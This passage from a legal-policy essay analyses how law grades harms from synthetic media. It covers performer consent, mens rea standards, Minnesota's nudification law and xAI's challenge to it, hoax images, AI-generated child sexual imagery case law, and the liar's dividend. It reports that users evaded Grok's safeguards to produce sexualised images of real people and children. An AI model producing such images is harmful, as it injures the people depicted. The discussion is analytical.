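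Legislators have responded by regulating the agreement. A 2024 California law makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a replica replace work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and binds a performer who had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The NO FAKES bill would limit licences from living adults to ten years. Such rules help performers with contracts but do less for somebody whose partner presses her to allow "just one" sexual image, where the only evidence may be a short exchange of messages.

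A face swap shows one person's face on another person's body, and both people need to consent. An actress might license her face for a scene filmed with a body double who does not know what the footage is for. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would protect the double only if something such as a birthmark made her identifiable.

### The dead

The dead cannot be asked for consent, so laws on replicas give the decision to heirs, who may have interests of their own. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched a synthetic video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. Pelkey's replica addressed his killer and spoke of forgiveness, in words written by his sister. The video included a disclosure that it was made with AI. The judge praised it and sentenced the killer to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors had requested.

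The family acted out of love and hid nothing, but Pelkey did not choose the words in the video, and the court was deciding how long to imprison someone. The relatives' consent determines who may complain about the video, but it gives no reason to believe that the video expresses what he would have said.

Estates can also object. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video generator, Sora, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful clips. Dead people who have no estate, or whose heirs don't care, lack this protection. Such protection would be undesirable for historical figures, since a film-maker should not need a descendant's permission to portray a slave trader unfavourably.

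### News and criticism

Depicting living people without their consent can also be useful. A news programme that plays the fake Biden robocall to explain how it worked uses a clone of his voice without permission, and its viewers benefit. A consent requirement would let the subjects of reporting veto it, and those with something to hide would be the most eager to do so. This is why each of the replica measures exempts criticism or satire, and why the TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes matters of public concern.

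The exemptions bring back the difficulties of the tests that consent was meant to replace, because whether a synthetic depiction of a prime minister is satire depends on what an audience would understand. Without the exemptions, though, the law would treat showing the swimming-pool video at the birthday party as a wrong, which few people would want.

### Permission to mislead

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, acknowledged that his office had used AI to make recorded calls in his voice in languages he does not speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. Adams had consented to the calls, which gave residents useful information about city jobs and events. Critics objected that residents who heard him speak Yiddish would wrongly believe he knew the language.

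The misled listeners lost little, but a bolder politician could use the same permission to deceive voters more seriously. A candidate might approve a synthetic video of herself pulling a child from a flood, or a fake recording of herself standing up to a foreign leader in a private meeting. For the flood video, a replica law would probably require only her permission, which she has given. Her consent waives only her own complaint, so voters who believed the rescue took place would still have one.

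## Intent and other states of mind

A candidate who approves a fake video of herself rescuing a child knows that it is fake and wants voters to believe it. A supporter who shares it may think it is real. Both could mislead the same number of voters, but most people would blame only the candidate. The difference is their state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea.

### The ladder

The Model Penal Code defines four states of mind. Strict liability, under which state of mind doesn't matter, comes below them.

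- **Purpose:** the person wants the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it.
- **Recklessness:** the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway.
- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it.

Suppose someone generates a video in which a restaurant's chef tells a trainee to serve spoiled chicken. Five people post it on different pages, and each post costs the restaurant $2,000 in cancelled bookings.

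| Who posts it | What they know and want | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| A rival owner | Knows it is fake and wants the restaurant to close | Purpose |
| The owner of a gossip page | Knows it is fake, wants only advertising money, but is sure bookings will fall | Knowledge |
| A food blogger | Has heard from one of the waiters that it is fake, and posts it without checking | Recklessness |
| A parent | Believes it, having missed a video generator's logo in the corner | Negligence |
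| A newsletter editor | Hires a specialist, who wrongly concludes that it is genuine | None of the four |

A rule that requires one state of mind also covers the more blameworthy ones. If the restaurant had to prove purpose, it could recover only $2,000, from the rival. If it had to prove only recklessness, it could recover $6,000, and under strict liability it could recover the full $10,000.

The difference between purpose and knowledge matters most when a statute requires intent to harm, because the gossip-page owner can truthfully say he had nothing against the chef. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem for images of adults by accepting actual harm in place of intent to harm.

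### Intent to make, to deceive or to harm

Statutes use "intent" for three different things. Intent to make an item means only that the person made it deliberately. Intent to deceive means wanting viewers to believe it is authentic, and intent to harm means wanting someone to suffer.

| Case | Intent to make | Intent to deceive | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swimming-pool video at the birthday party | Yes | No | No |
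| The Biden robocalls, as Kramer explained them | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fake nude of a classmate, labelled as fake and sent round to humiliate her | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rival's post of the chef video | No, someone else made it | Yes | Yes |

California's AB 2839 covered media that someone had "intentionally" created or altered. This requirement excludes almost nobody, because people rarely make synthetic media by accident. Montana's law required an intent to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, and the word "otherwise" implies that injury is a kind of deception. But either can occur without the other, as when a flattering fake deceives voters or a labelled fake injures a candidate. Hawaii's recklessness standard failed partly because it concerned the effect on an election, not falsity.

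The state of mind a rule should require depends on the wrong it addresses. The English offence of creating an intimate image requires only intent to create it and no reasonable belief in consent, which makes sense if making the image is the wrong. A requirement of intent to deceive would acquit a boy who made a fake nude of someone and labelled it as fake. The EU's disclosure rule applies regardless of intent, but it requires only a label.

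### How courts infer state of mind

Defendants rarely admit to malice, so judges and juries infer it from conduct. The FCC, for example, relied on Kramer's choice of a local telephone number. A court might also consider whether the defendant hid his identity, whom he sent the file to, and what he did when someone told him it was fake.

American courts limit these inferences. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a criminal jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Jurors may still draw that conclusion. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The blogger would meet this test only if he had, say, refused to open a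 message from the chef.

AI tools may make the maker's intent easier to prove. Someone who asks an image generator to make a scene look like hidden-camera footage has described their aim in writing, and the company that runs the generator may have kept the request. A person who reposts the result without comment leaves almost no evidence of their intent.

### Why American speech law requires fault

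In 1960 the New York Times printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several small errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. Under Alabama law the newspaper had to prove the facts true to defend itself, even if it had printed them in good faith, and a jury awarded Sullivan $500,000.

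In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the award and held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in free debate, and that people who must guarantee every fact will avoid saying even true things. The newspaper could have found the errors by checking its own files, but the Court considered this failure negligence at most. Under this standard, the parent who missed the logo would not be liable if the chef were a public official, such as a mayor.

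Private people need to prove less. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states choose the standard for defamation of private individuals, as long as it required some fault. Most states chose negligence, so the chef could probably win against the parent but not against the newsletter editor.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended the reasoning to threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, who became so frightened that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two. It held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threats of violence.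 The Court reasoned that people might otherwise keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear of misjudging how their words sound. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought that a reasonable-person test was enough, as it is for some other kinds of unprotected speech.

The closest precedent for companies that supply other people's speech may be *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck it down because a cautious bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books.

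### Grok and Minnesota's nudification law

Around the start of 2026, X let users edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and post the results with one click. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony from RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, that researchers estimated about 65% of the images created over 11 days were photorealistic and sexualised. That was 3 million images, or 190 a minute, and about 23,000 of them showed children. Because "sexualised" is a loose term, these estimates do not measure how many of the people shown appeared nude.

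The brief also lists lawsuits against xAI by five children in a class action, by two Arkansas families over images of their daughters, and by a British member of parliament over fake images of her being drugged for sexual assault. In its own complaint, xAI cites 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the company describes its safeguards as "rigorous" and has begun suing users it accuses of evading them.

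Minnesota responded with a law aimed at nudification tools, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called HF 1606. It defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not "allow a user" to nudify images with it. The law exempts tools that depend on the user's own technical or artistic skill.

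The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The people depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law does not use words such as "knowingly" or "recklessly", and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, calls it a strict-liability law. The word "allow" might give a court some room to disagree, because people ordinarily allow only what they know about or could prevent. The state did not propose that reading in its brief.

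Legislators passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, and even the ACLU of Minnesota, the state's leading civil liberties group, supported it (*HF 1606*, 2026).

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It objected that the law regulates speech by its content, has no exceptions for art, journalism or consent, and exposes a company to penalties even if the company forbids nudification and enforces the ban. It argued that existing laws against publishing such images restrict less speech.

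Reason's *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) agrees with xAI. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a service might break it by letting a woman generate a picture of herself in a bikini. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department did not take a side on whether to block the law, HF 1606, but argued that it goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

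The state's main replies were as follows.

- **A tool is not speech.** Grok's image feature produces what users request, so the law regulates a product. It therefore needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.
- **The harm begins at creation.** Laws against publication apply too late, and more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.
- **Other means remain.** Adults can take real nude photographs of themselves, and satirists can use ordinary editing software. The realism requirement also excludes obvious parody.
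- **xAI knows what is happening.** It can count the illegal uses and, by its own account, can switch off the feature selectively.

The argument about tools is weaker than the one about timing. Whether an edit breaks the law depends on what the picture shows and how real it seems, so the law looks like a regulation of content.

The state's answer on state of mind is also incomplete. The state argues in its brief that xAI cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" about the natural consequences of its technology. If the state is right about xAI's knowledge, it could probably prove that xAI was reckless. But xAI's fault wouldn't explain why a law needs no fault requirement. A small developer who had tested its tool carefully and knew of no misuse would face the same maximum penalty.

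The state also relied on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a Supreme Court case about free software that people used to copy music illegally. The Court recognised that suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy when millions of users break the law. But it held the distributors liable because they had promoted their software for infringement. The precedent is therefore better support for suing a company that advertises an app for undressing women than for strict liability for a general image editor.

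### The courts' decisions so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban temporarily, and on 4 September he refused to block it for the rest of the case. He thought xAI would have acted sooner if it had feared serious harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. xAI appealed the same day.

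By then xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). Both sides can cite this change, which suggests that a company can comply without shutting down its whole product, but also that the threat of penalties can lead companies to remove lawful uses before a court has ruled on any of them.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit barred enforcement of Minnesota's AI nudification ban while it considers xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence with no reasons. The same court had held Mary Franson's 16-month delay against her in the election deepfake case, whereas xAI had waited less than three months. Courts usually consider who is likely to win before they grant such an order, so it is modestly encouraging for xAI, but nobody can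 tell which argument persuaded the judges.

In early November, while the court was still reviewing the case, Kosseff wrote that its decision may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company can be held liable. The court could instead decide the appeal on narrower grounds, such as xAI's delay or whether it can raise its users' free-speech claims. The state's request to dismiss the lawsuit is on hold in the trial court.

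### Whose intent counts

Several parties can contribute to one intimate deepfake. A user types a request, a model generates the image, a platform recommends it and a stranger reshares it.

| Party | What it usually knows | Evidence of its state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whom the image shows, what he asked for, and often whether she agreed | Prompts, uploaded photographs and messages |
| AI company | How often its tool makes such images, but rarely anything about this one | Test results, complaints and design decisions |
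| Platform | That the post is popular, and what it shows if someone reports it | Reports, and how quickly staff acted |
| Stranger | Only the file and its caption | Comments, and what he did after a correction |

A model has no intent in law, because the law assigns intent to people and, through their employees, to companies. A harm can therefore occur without an intentional wrongdoer. For example, a man might ask a tool to show his colleague in a summer dress and get a realistic topless picture of her, which appears automatically on his public page. Neither he nor the company's engineers intended this. If the law requires intent, she has no claim against anyone.

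A company usually knows that misuse happens but doesn't know about each case. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms did not aid a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group responsible used their services and recommending its posts through the same algorithms they used for everything else. The ruling interpreted one federal statute, so legislators can still impose wider duties within constitutional limits.

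Section 230, a federal law, also protects platforms from liability for content other people provide, and HF 1606 leaves it in place. The law applies more naturally to a website that hosts a stranger's picture than to a company whose own model generated it, but the Supreme Court has not decided how it applies to generated images. When one service both generates a picture and posts it, as Grok did on X, a court might have to treat the generating and the posting differently.

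A fair approach would hold users responsible for what they ask for, and AI companies for foreseeable misuse they could reasonably have prevented. Platforms and strangers would usually be responsible once they had good reason to know what the image was. A platform that designs its recommendations to promote sexual fakes should be responsible even without a warning about each one.

### Duties of care in place of intent

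Negligence offers a middle course between proving malice and strict liability. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested a test. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose an image tool handles 10 million photo edits a month and, without a filter, one edit in 10,000 produces an intimate deepfake. If a court values the average harm at $5,000, the expected loss from these 1,000 images is $5 million a month. A filter that costs $300,000 and stops 90% of them prevents $4.5 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent.

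A stricter filter would stop half of the remaining 100 images. Leaving it out is not negligent, because the filter would cost $2 million a month, mostly by also blocking lawful edits, and would prevent only $250,000 of harm.

| Rule | What the company owes for the 100 remaining images | Is the stricter filter worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing | No |
| Strict liability for actual harm | $500,000 | No, it saves $250,000 |
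| HF 1606 at its maximum penalty | $50 million | Yes, it saves $25 million |

In this example, the size of the penalty is the main threat to lawful edits. Strict liability for actual harm would lead the company to take the same precautions as negligence would, but it would also compensate the 100 women whose images got through. HF 1606 sets only a maximum penalty, so a court could impose much less, but a cautious company may plan for the maximum.

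The formula has weaknesses. Courts have no agreed way to put a dollar value on humiliation, and $5,000 may be far too low. One woman told Minnesota legislators that she missed two months of work and went into debt after a man she knew made sexual images of her. A jury may also struggle to judge an AI company's safeguards without expert help.

Legislators can make the duty more specific by requiring companies to test for nudification before release, block sexual edits of uploaded photographs of real people, keep records that identify repeat offenders, and act on complaints. The EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes already works partly in this way, because a general-purpose tool with adequate safeguards can fall outside the ban.

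American courts would be more likely to uphold such a duty than strict liability, since *Gertz* allows private individuals to bring defamation claims based on negligence. *Counterman* makes the outcome less certain, although it concerned a criminal conviction, not a civil claim.

### The case for and against intent

A test based on state of mind separates malice from error better than any other. The rival owner and the newsletter editor posted the same video and did the same damage, but only the rival is likely to make another one. A rule that treated them alike would punish carelessness, bad luck and spite equally, and would discourage people from sharing genuine recordings of wrongdoing in case one turned out to be fake. This argument seems decisive for prison sentences.

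The main objection to grading by intent is that the victim's injury does not depend on what the maker was thinking. One woman who testified for HF 1606 was afraid to leave her house for weeks after she learned that a trusted friend had used a family photograph to make pornographic videos of her. A court's finding that he acted out of lust and not cruelty would not reduce that fear. Intent is also often impossible to establish when the maker is anonymous.

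These objections are strongest against using intent to decide whether an image should be removed or a victim compensated. A removal rule that required proof of malice would leave the image online during the investigation, and even an innocent sharer loses little by having to delete it. The objections are weaker against using intent to choose between a warning and prison.

State of mind can also change after publication. The parent who posted the chef video in good faith was merely careless. If the restaurant then sends her clear proof that the video is fake and she leaves it up, she is knowingly showing people a fake. A notice is therefore useful even if she ignores it, because it is easier to establish what she received and when than what she believed.

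## Harms with no real person depicted or no viewer misled

The fake chef video showed a real chef who had not agreed to it, and viewers believed it. Some harms lack at least one of these features. A fake picture of a disaster may show no real person who could consent, and everyone who sees a sexual image of an invented child may know that software generated it. When someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake, no synthetic media is involved.

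### Invented events and people

Early on 4 December 2025, after a minor earthquake in Lancashire, England, a picture spread on social media that seemed to show the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. Network Rail halted trains and sent a team to inspect it. The bridge was undamaged, and the line had fully reopened by 2 a.m., according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). The news site Futurism counted 32 passenger and freight services delayed or halted. The law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) notes that the picture's origin is unverified, though people suspect AI.

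Nobody appears to have applied any law to the hoax. Railway News' *Network Rail* reports that the transport police knew about it but that no formal investigation followed. English law does have offences that might fit:

- **False communications:** the Online Safety Act 2023 punishes knowingly false messages, but only if the sender intends to cause psychological or physical harm. A prankster who wanted attention might not qualify.
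- **Forgery:** the required prejudice can come from someone acting on a false instrument in the course of a duty, which describes the staff who stopped the trains. A prosecutor would have to prove that the maker intended them to do so.
- **Public nuisance:** this offence covers recklessly causing serious inconvenience to the public. It is probably the best fit, though a court might not consider a short closure at night serious enough.

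China has a more direct offence of fabricating and spreading false information. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026) records that police detained the maker of a fake video of a tourist bridge collapsing for this offence. An offence this broad covers fakes that depict no real person, but officials can also use it against people who report real accidents. In the United States it would probably be struck down under *Alvarez*, although a narrower law against hoaxes that shut down a railway might be upheld.

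The consent criterion does not apply to the Lancaster case, because the picture showed a bridge and no person. Deception works well, since the picture misled the people responsible for passengers' safety and the consequences of their mistake are easy to describe. The use of AI adds little to the grade, because an old photograph of a different bridge could have stopped the same trains. Technical features would have been more useful for checking the picture than for grading the harm. If it had carried a provenance mark, a controller could have learned in seconds that it was synthetic. Without one, Network Rail would still have had to send the team, because a missing mark does not show that a picture is genuine.

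Someone who collects donations with a generated picture of a crying child in a flood commits fraud, even though the child doesn't exist. If they post the picture only to attract followers, few laws apply. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers subjects that could plausibly exist, but the EU's disclosure duty doesn't bind private users.

### Sexual images of children who do not exist

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children whether or not the images were obscene. It reasoned that the images are a lasting record of abuse, that circulating them adds to the harm, and that selling them pays for more abuse. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states also punish people for possessing them at home. Both decisions rest on protecting the children in the pictures, so they do not directly cover images that depict no real child.

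Congress tried to cover such images in 1996 by banning any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck this ban down, because it reached speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The ban would also have covered serious films about teenagers. The government offered four justifications:

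1. **Offenders could use the images to seduce children.** The Court answered that seducing children is already a crime, and that the government cannot ban material for adults because children might see it.
2. **The images encourage offenders.** The Court required a direct connection to imminent crime, not a general tendency.
3. **The images sustain the market for real ones.** The Court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if generated pictures would sell as well.
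4. **Police cannot tell the two apart.** The Court held that the government may not ban lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The Court did not rule on pictures made by altering photographs of real children, which involve an actual victim.

Congress then turned to obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The 2003 law, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers drawings and computer images and does not require that the child exist. Congress gave these offenses the same penalties as those involving images of real children, grading the two alike. In *United States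 v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction under this law for receiving obscene anime images. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The Seventh Circuit applied this rule to AI images in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images show no actual child.

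The Seventh Circuit rejected the government's argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene material depicting adults, because *Stanley* was based on the privacy of the home and not on the content of the films. It also found that the government had repeated the four arguments that failed in 2002. The Supreme Court had left open the possibility of proving a much stronger link between such images and child abuse, but the government offered no such proof. The judges therefore upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but admitted misgivings about applying a precedent that predates modern image generators.

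The ruling covers only this defendant's possession of the images at home. The charges of producing and distributing them and of sending them to a minor remain. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the scale of AI-made material at least warrants reconsidering the 2002 reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

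| Material | Distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Images of real children | Crime | Crime |
| Generated images of invented children, obscene | Crime | Protected in *Anderegg*; other appeals courts may differ |
| Generated images of invented children, not obscene | Protected | Protected |
| Obscene images of adults | Crime | Protected |

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* has applied since 1 September 2025. It punishes anyone who knowingly possesses, views or promotes obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated. A first offence is a state jail felony, which carries up to two years, and repeat offences are graded higher. The law also makes it a crime to use a real child's image with intent to train an AI model to produce child pornography. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex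 Abuse Images* (2026) describes *Anderegg* as a potential test for the Texas law. The *Anderegg* decision does not bind Texas courts, and it threatens only the ban on possession inside the home.

These images get the lowest grade on deception and consent, and their makers may not intend to hurt anyone, so a grave grade needs another basis. One is the content itself, as in obscenity law, under which a community may condemn a picture without identifying a victim. English law goes further than American law by punishing possession of an indecent image that looks like a photograph of a child in the same way as possession of a real photograph. The difference reflects American protection of speech more than disagreement about how serious the images are.

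Another basis is the risk to real children. The evidence that viewing such material causes abuse is inconclusive. The Seventh Circuit cited a 2021 US Sentencing Commission report in which 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. It also cited a 2012 report which found that viewing alone, without other risk factors, does not seem to cause sexual offending. These findings can't settle whether viewing causes abuse, because people who already want to abuse children may be more likely to seek out the images.

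The burden on investigators is a stronger argument. The concurring opinion in *Anderegg* notes that generated images divert police resources from finding real victims, and that offenders may disguise real photographs as generated ones. It also cites research that found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If a model learned from such images, its making wronged real children, and demand for its output could create demand for more such images. The government did not raise this point, and the court had too little evidence to assess it.

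Technical features are more useful than the three legal questions for grading these images, but only on some of the grounds for punishing them. Only photorealistic images can divert investigators, and only an AI model can be trained on photographs of abuse at this scale. Grading on these two grounds alone would place a photorealistic generated image above a hand-drawn cartoon. The federal and Texas laws cover both kinds of image, so for the cartoon they depend on the judgement that its content is obscene. Sending any such image to a child deserves a high grade however the image was made, because that child is a real victim.

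### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

*CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic political video, cites an Associated Press report that in September 2025 President Trump said a video of items thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated it was real. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when convincing fakes make it easier to deny genuine recordings.

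Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. They ran five preregistered experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in total. Participants read or watched news stories about four real political scandals, followed by a hypothetical response from the politician. EGAP, a network of political scientists, explains the two kinds of false denial in its summary, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In one, the politician argues that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation. In the other, he blames a smear by his opponents and calls on his supporters to stand by him. The researchers compared these with ordinary denials, apologies and silence.

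Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, among his own party's supporters and others, and helped him more than apologising or saying nothing. Schiff and colleagues found that the denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Fact-checking could remove this gain in support. The denials had no measurable effect on general trust in the media.

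Nobody appears to have replicated these experiments directly, and the finding about video may not last. They were run before the current video generators existed, when viewers had more reason to treat footage as proof. Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder about deepfakes weakened even an unedited recording, although the reminder came from the researchers and not from an accused politician.

Outside the laboratory, denials do not always succeed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said in a post that footage of him and another politician was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds less trust and more uncertainty in the replies to Ardol than in the replies to a post containing an actual deepfake. Many people judged his claim by his reputation, and some answered that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. People who reply to politicians are not a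 representative sample, but the case suggests that a denial's success depends on the credibility of the person making it.

In court, claiming that a recording is fake can help a defendant even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that someone cloned the voice giving an unlawful order. The claim may delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight that judges give the recording.

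When someone dismisses an authentic recording as fake, there is no synthetic media to grade. Deception and intent still describe the wrong, since the denier knows the recording is real and wants people to think otherwise, but he deceives them through a statement. American law usually protects such statements, as it protected a false claim to a military medal in *United States v. Alvarez*. The exceptions are perjury, if he lies under oath, and perhaps defamation, if he falsely accuses a named journalist of faking the recording.

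Technical features offer more help with this problem than with any other in this section, but they must be attached to genuine recordings. A camera can sign a file as it records, so that anyone can check its origin later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the effect by treating the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though a detector has passed it. If G is the number of unsigned genuine recordings, F the number of fakes, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, then:

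Liar's dividend = F(1 − s) ÷ [F(1 − s) + G(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical set of 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, a detector catches 60% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. The dividend depends heavily on how many people sign.

| Genuine recordings that are signed | Dividend on signed recordings | Dividend on unsigned recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 4% |
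| 80% | 0% | 19% |
| 95% | 0% | 48% |

Signing recordings protects the people who do it, but makes it easier to disbelieve everyone else. A news agency can buy cameras that sign, but a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone cannot add a signature afterwards. Most platforms in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues stripped marks from uploads, and they would also have to stop doing that. A court or platform that treated unsigned recordings as probably fake would most help people whose wrongdoing only a passer-by had filmed.

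### Many harmless items

A channel might post fifty clips a day of otters riding buses, each clearly labeled as AI-generated. The clips deceive nobody, show no real person and aren't meant to hurt anyone, so each gets the lowest grade under every legal test. The worry is that millions of such clips could make people doubt recordings in general.

Some experiments support the first step of this argument. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of both fake and authentic videos. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. This result may be relevant to social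 media feeds, which now contain such a mixture. Vaccari and Chadwick found that the uncertainty caused by their clipped Obama video was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

Other results, including the finding by Schiff and colleagues on trust in the media, show no general loss of trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a large, nationally representative sample of British adults. The labels lowered the perceived accuracy of the text and reduced interest in the policy it described, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the policy or concern about misinformation online. Credibility warnings on some items can even raise belief in items without warnings, and this effect persists after researchers explain how the labelling works.

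None of these experiments tests the argument directly. They measure reactions to a few items within minutes, whereas the supposed harm builds up over years. A comparison group that has never seen synthetic media is now hard to find, and surveys that track trust over time would also pick up the effects of politics and ordinary false news. The null results make an immediate collapse of trust unlikely but are compatible with a slow decline.

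If volume does cause harm, technical features are more useful for addressing it than the legal tests. Marks or labels let a platform identify synthetic clips so that it can count them, limit their share of a feed or let users filter them out. They give no reason to punish the maker of a later clip more than the maker of the first. The Digital Services Act takes a more sensible approach than punishing individual makers, because it requires the largest platforms to reduce risks across their whole service. This makes the companies that choose how much synthetic media each user sees responsible for the harm.

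## Combining the criteria into a grade

A labelled clip of otters riding a bus gets the mildest possible answers on deception, consent and intent, and the Hong Kong video call gets the worst. Most synthetic media falls between them, so a grader needs a way to combine the answers. The simplest way is to record yes or no for deception, missing consent and intent to harm, which gives eight possible combinations.

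| Deception | No consent | Intent to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A film that makes its lead actor look younger, with his agreement |
| Yes | No | No | The council's phone message in the councillor's cloned voice |
| No | Yes | No | The swimming-pool video at the birthday party |
| No | No | Yes | An obviously generated clip of an attack on an invented woman, which a man sends to his former partner to frighten her |
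| Yes | Yes | No | The Biden robocalls, as Kramer explained them |
| Yes | No | Yes | A generated picture of a crying child, which a swindler uses to collect flood donations |
| No | Yes | Yes | A fake nude of a classmate, labelled as fake and sent round to humiliate her |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The Hong Kong video call |

An item that shows no real person gets a "no" for missing consent, because there was nobody to ask.

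### Rules that count the answers

A legislator could punish only items with a yes in all three columns, which is roughly how Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence works. This rule covers one of the eight possible combinations. It excludes the fake nude of the classmate, because nobody believed it was real, and the flood appeal, because the child does not exist.

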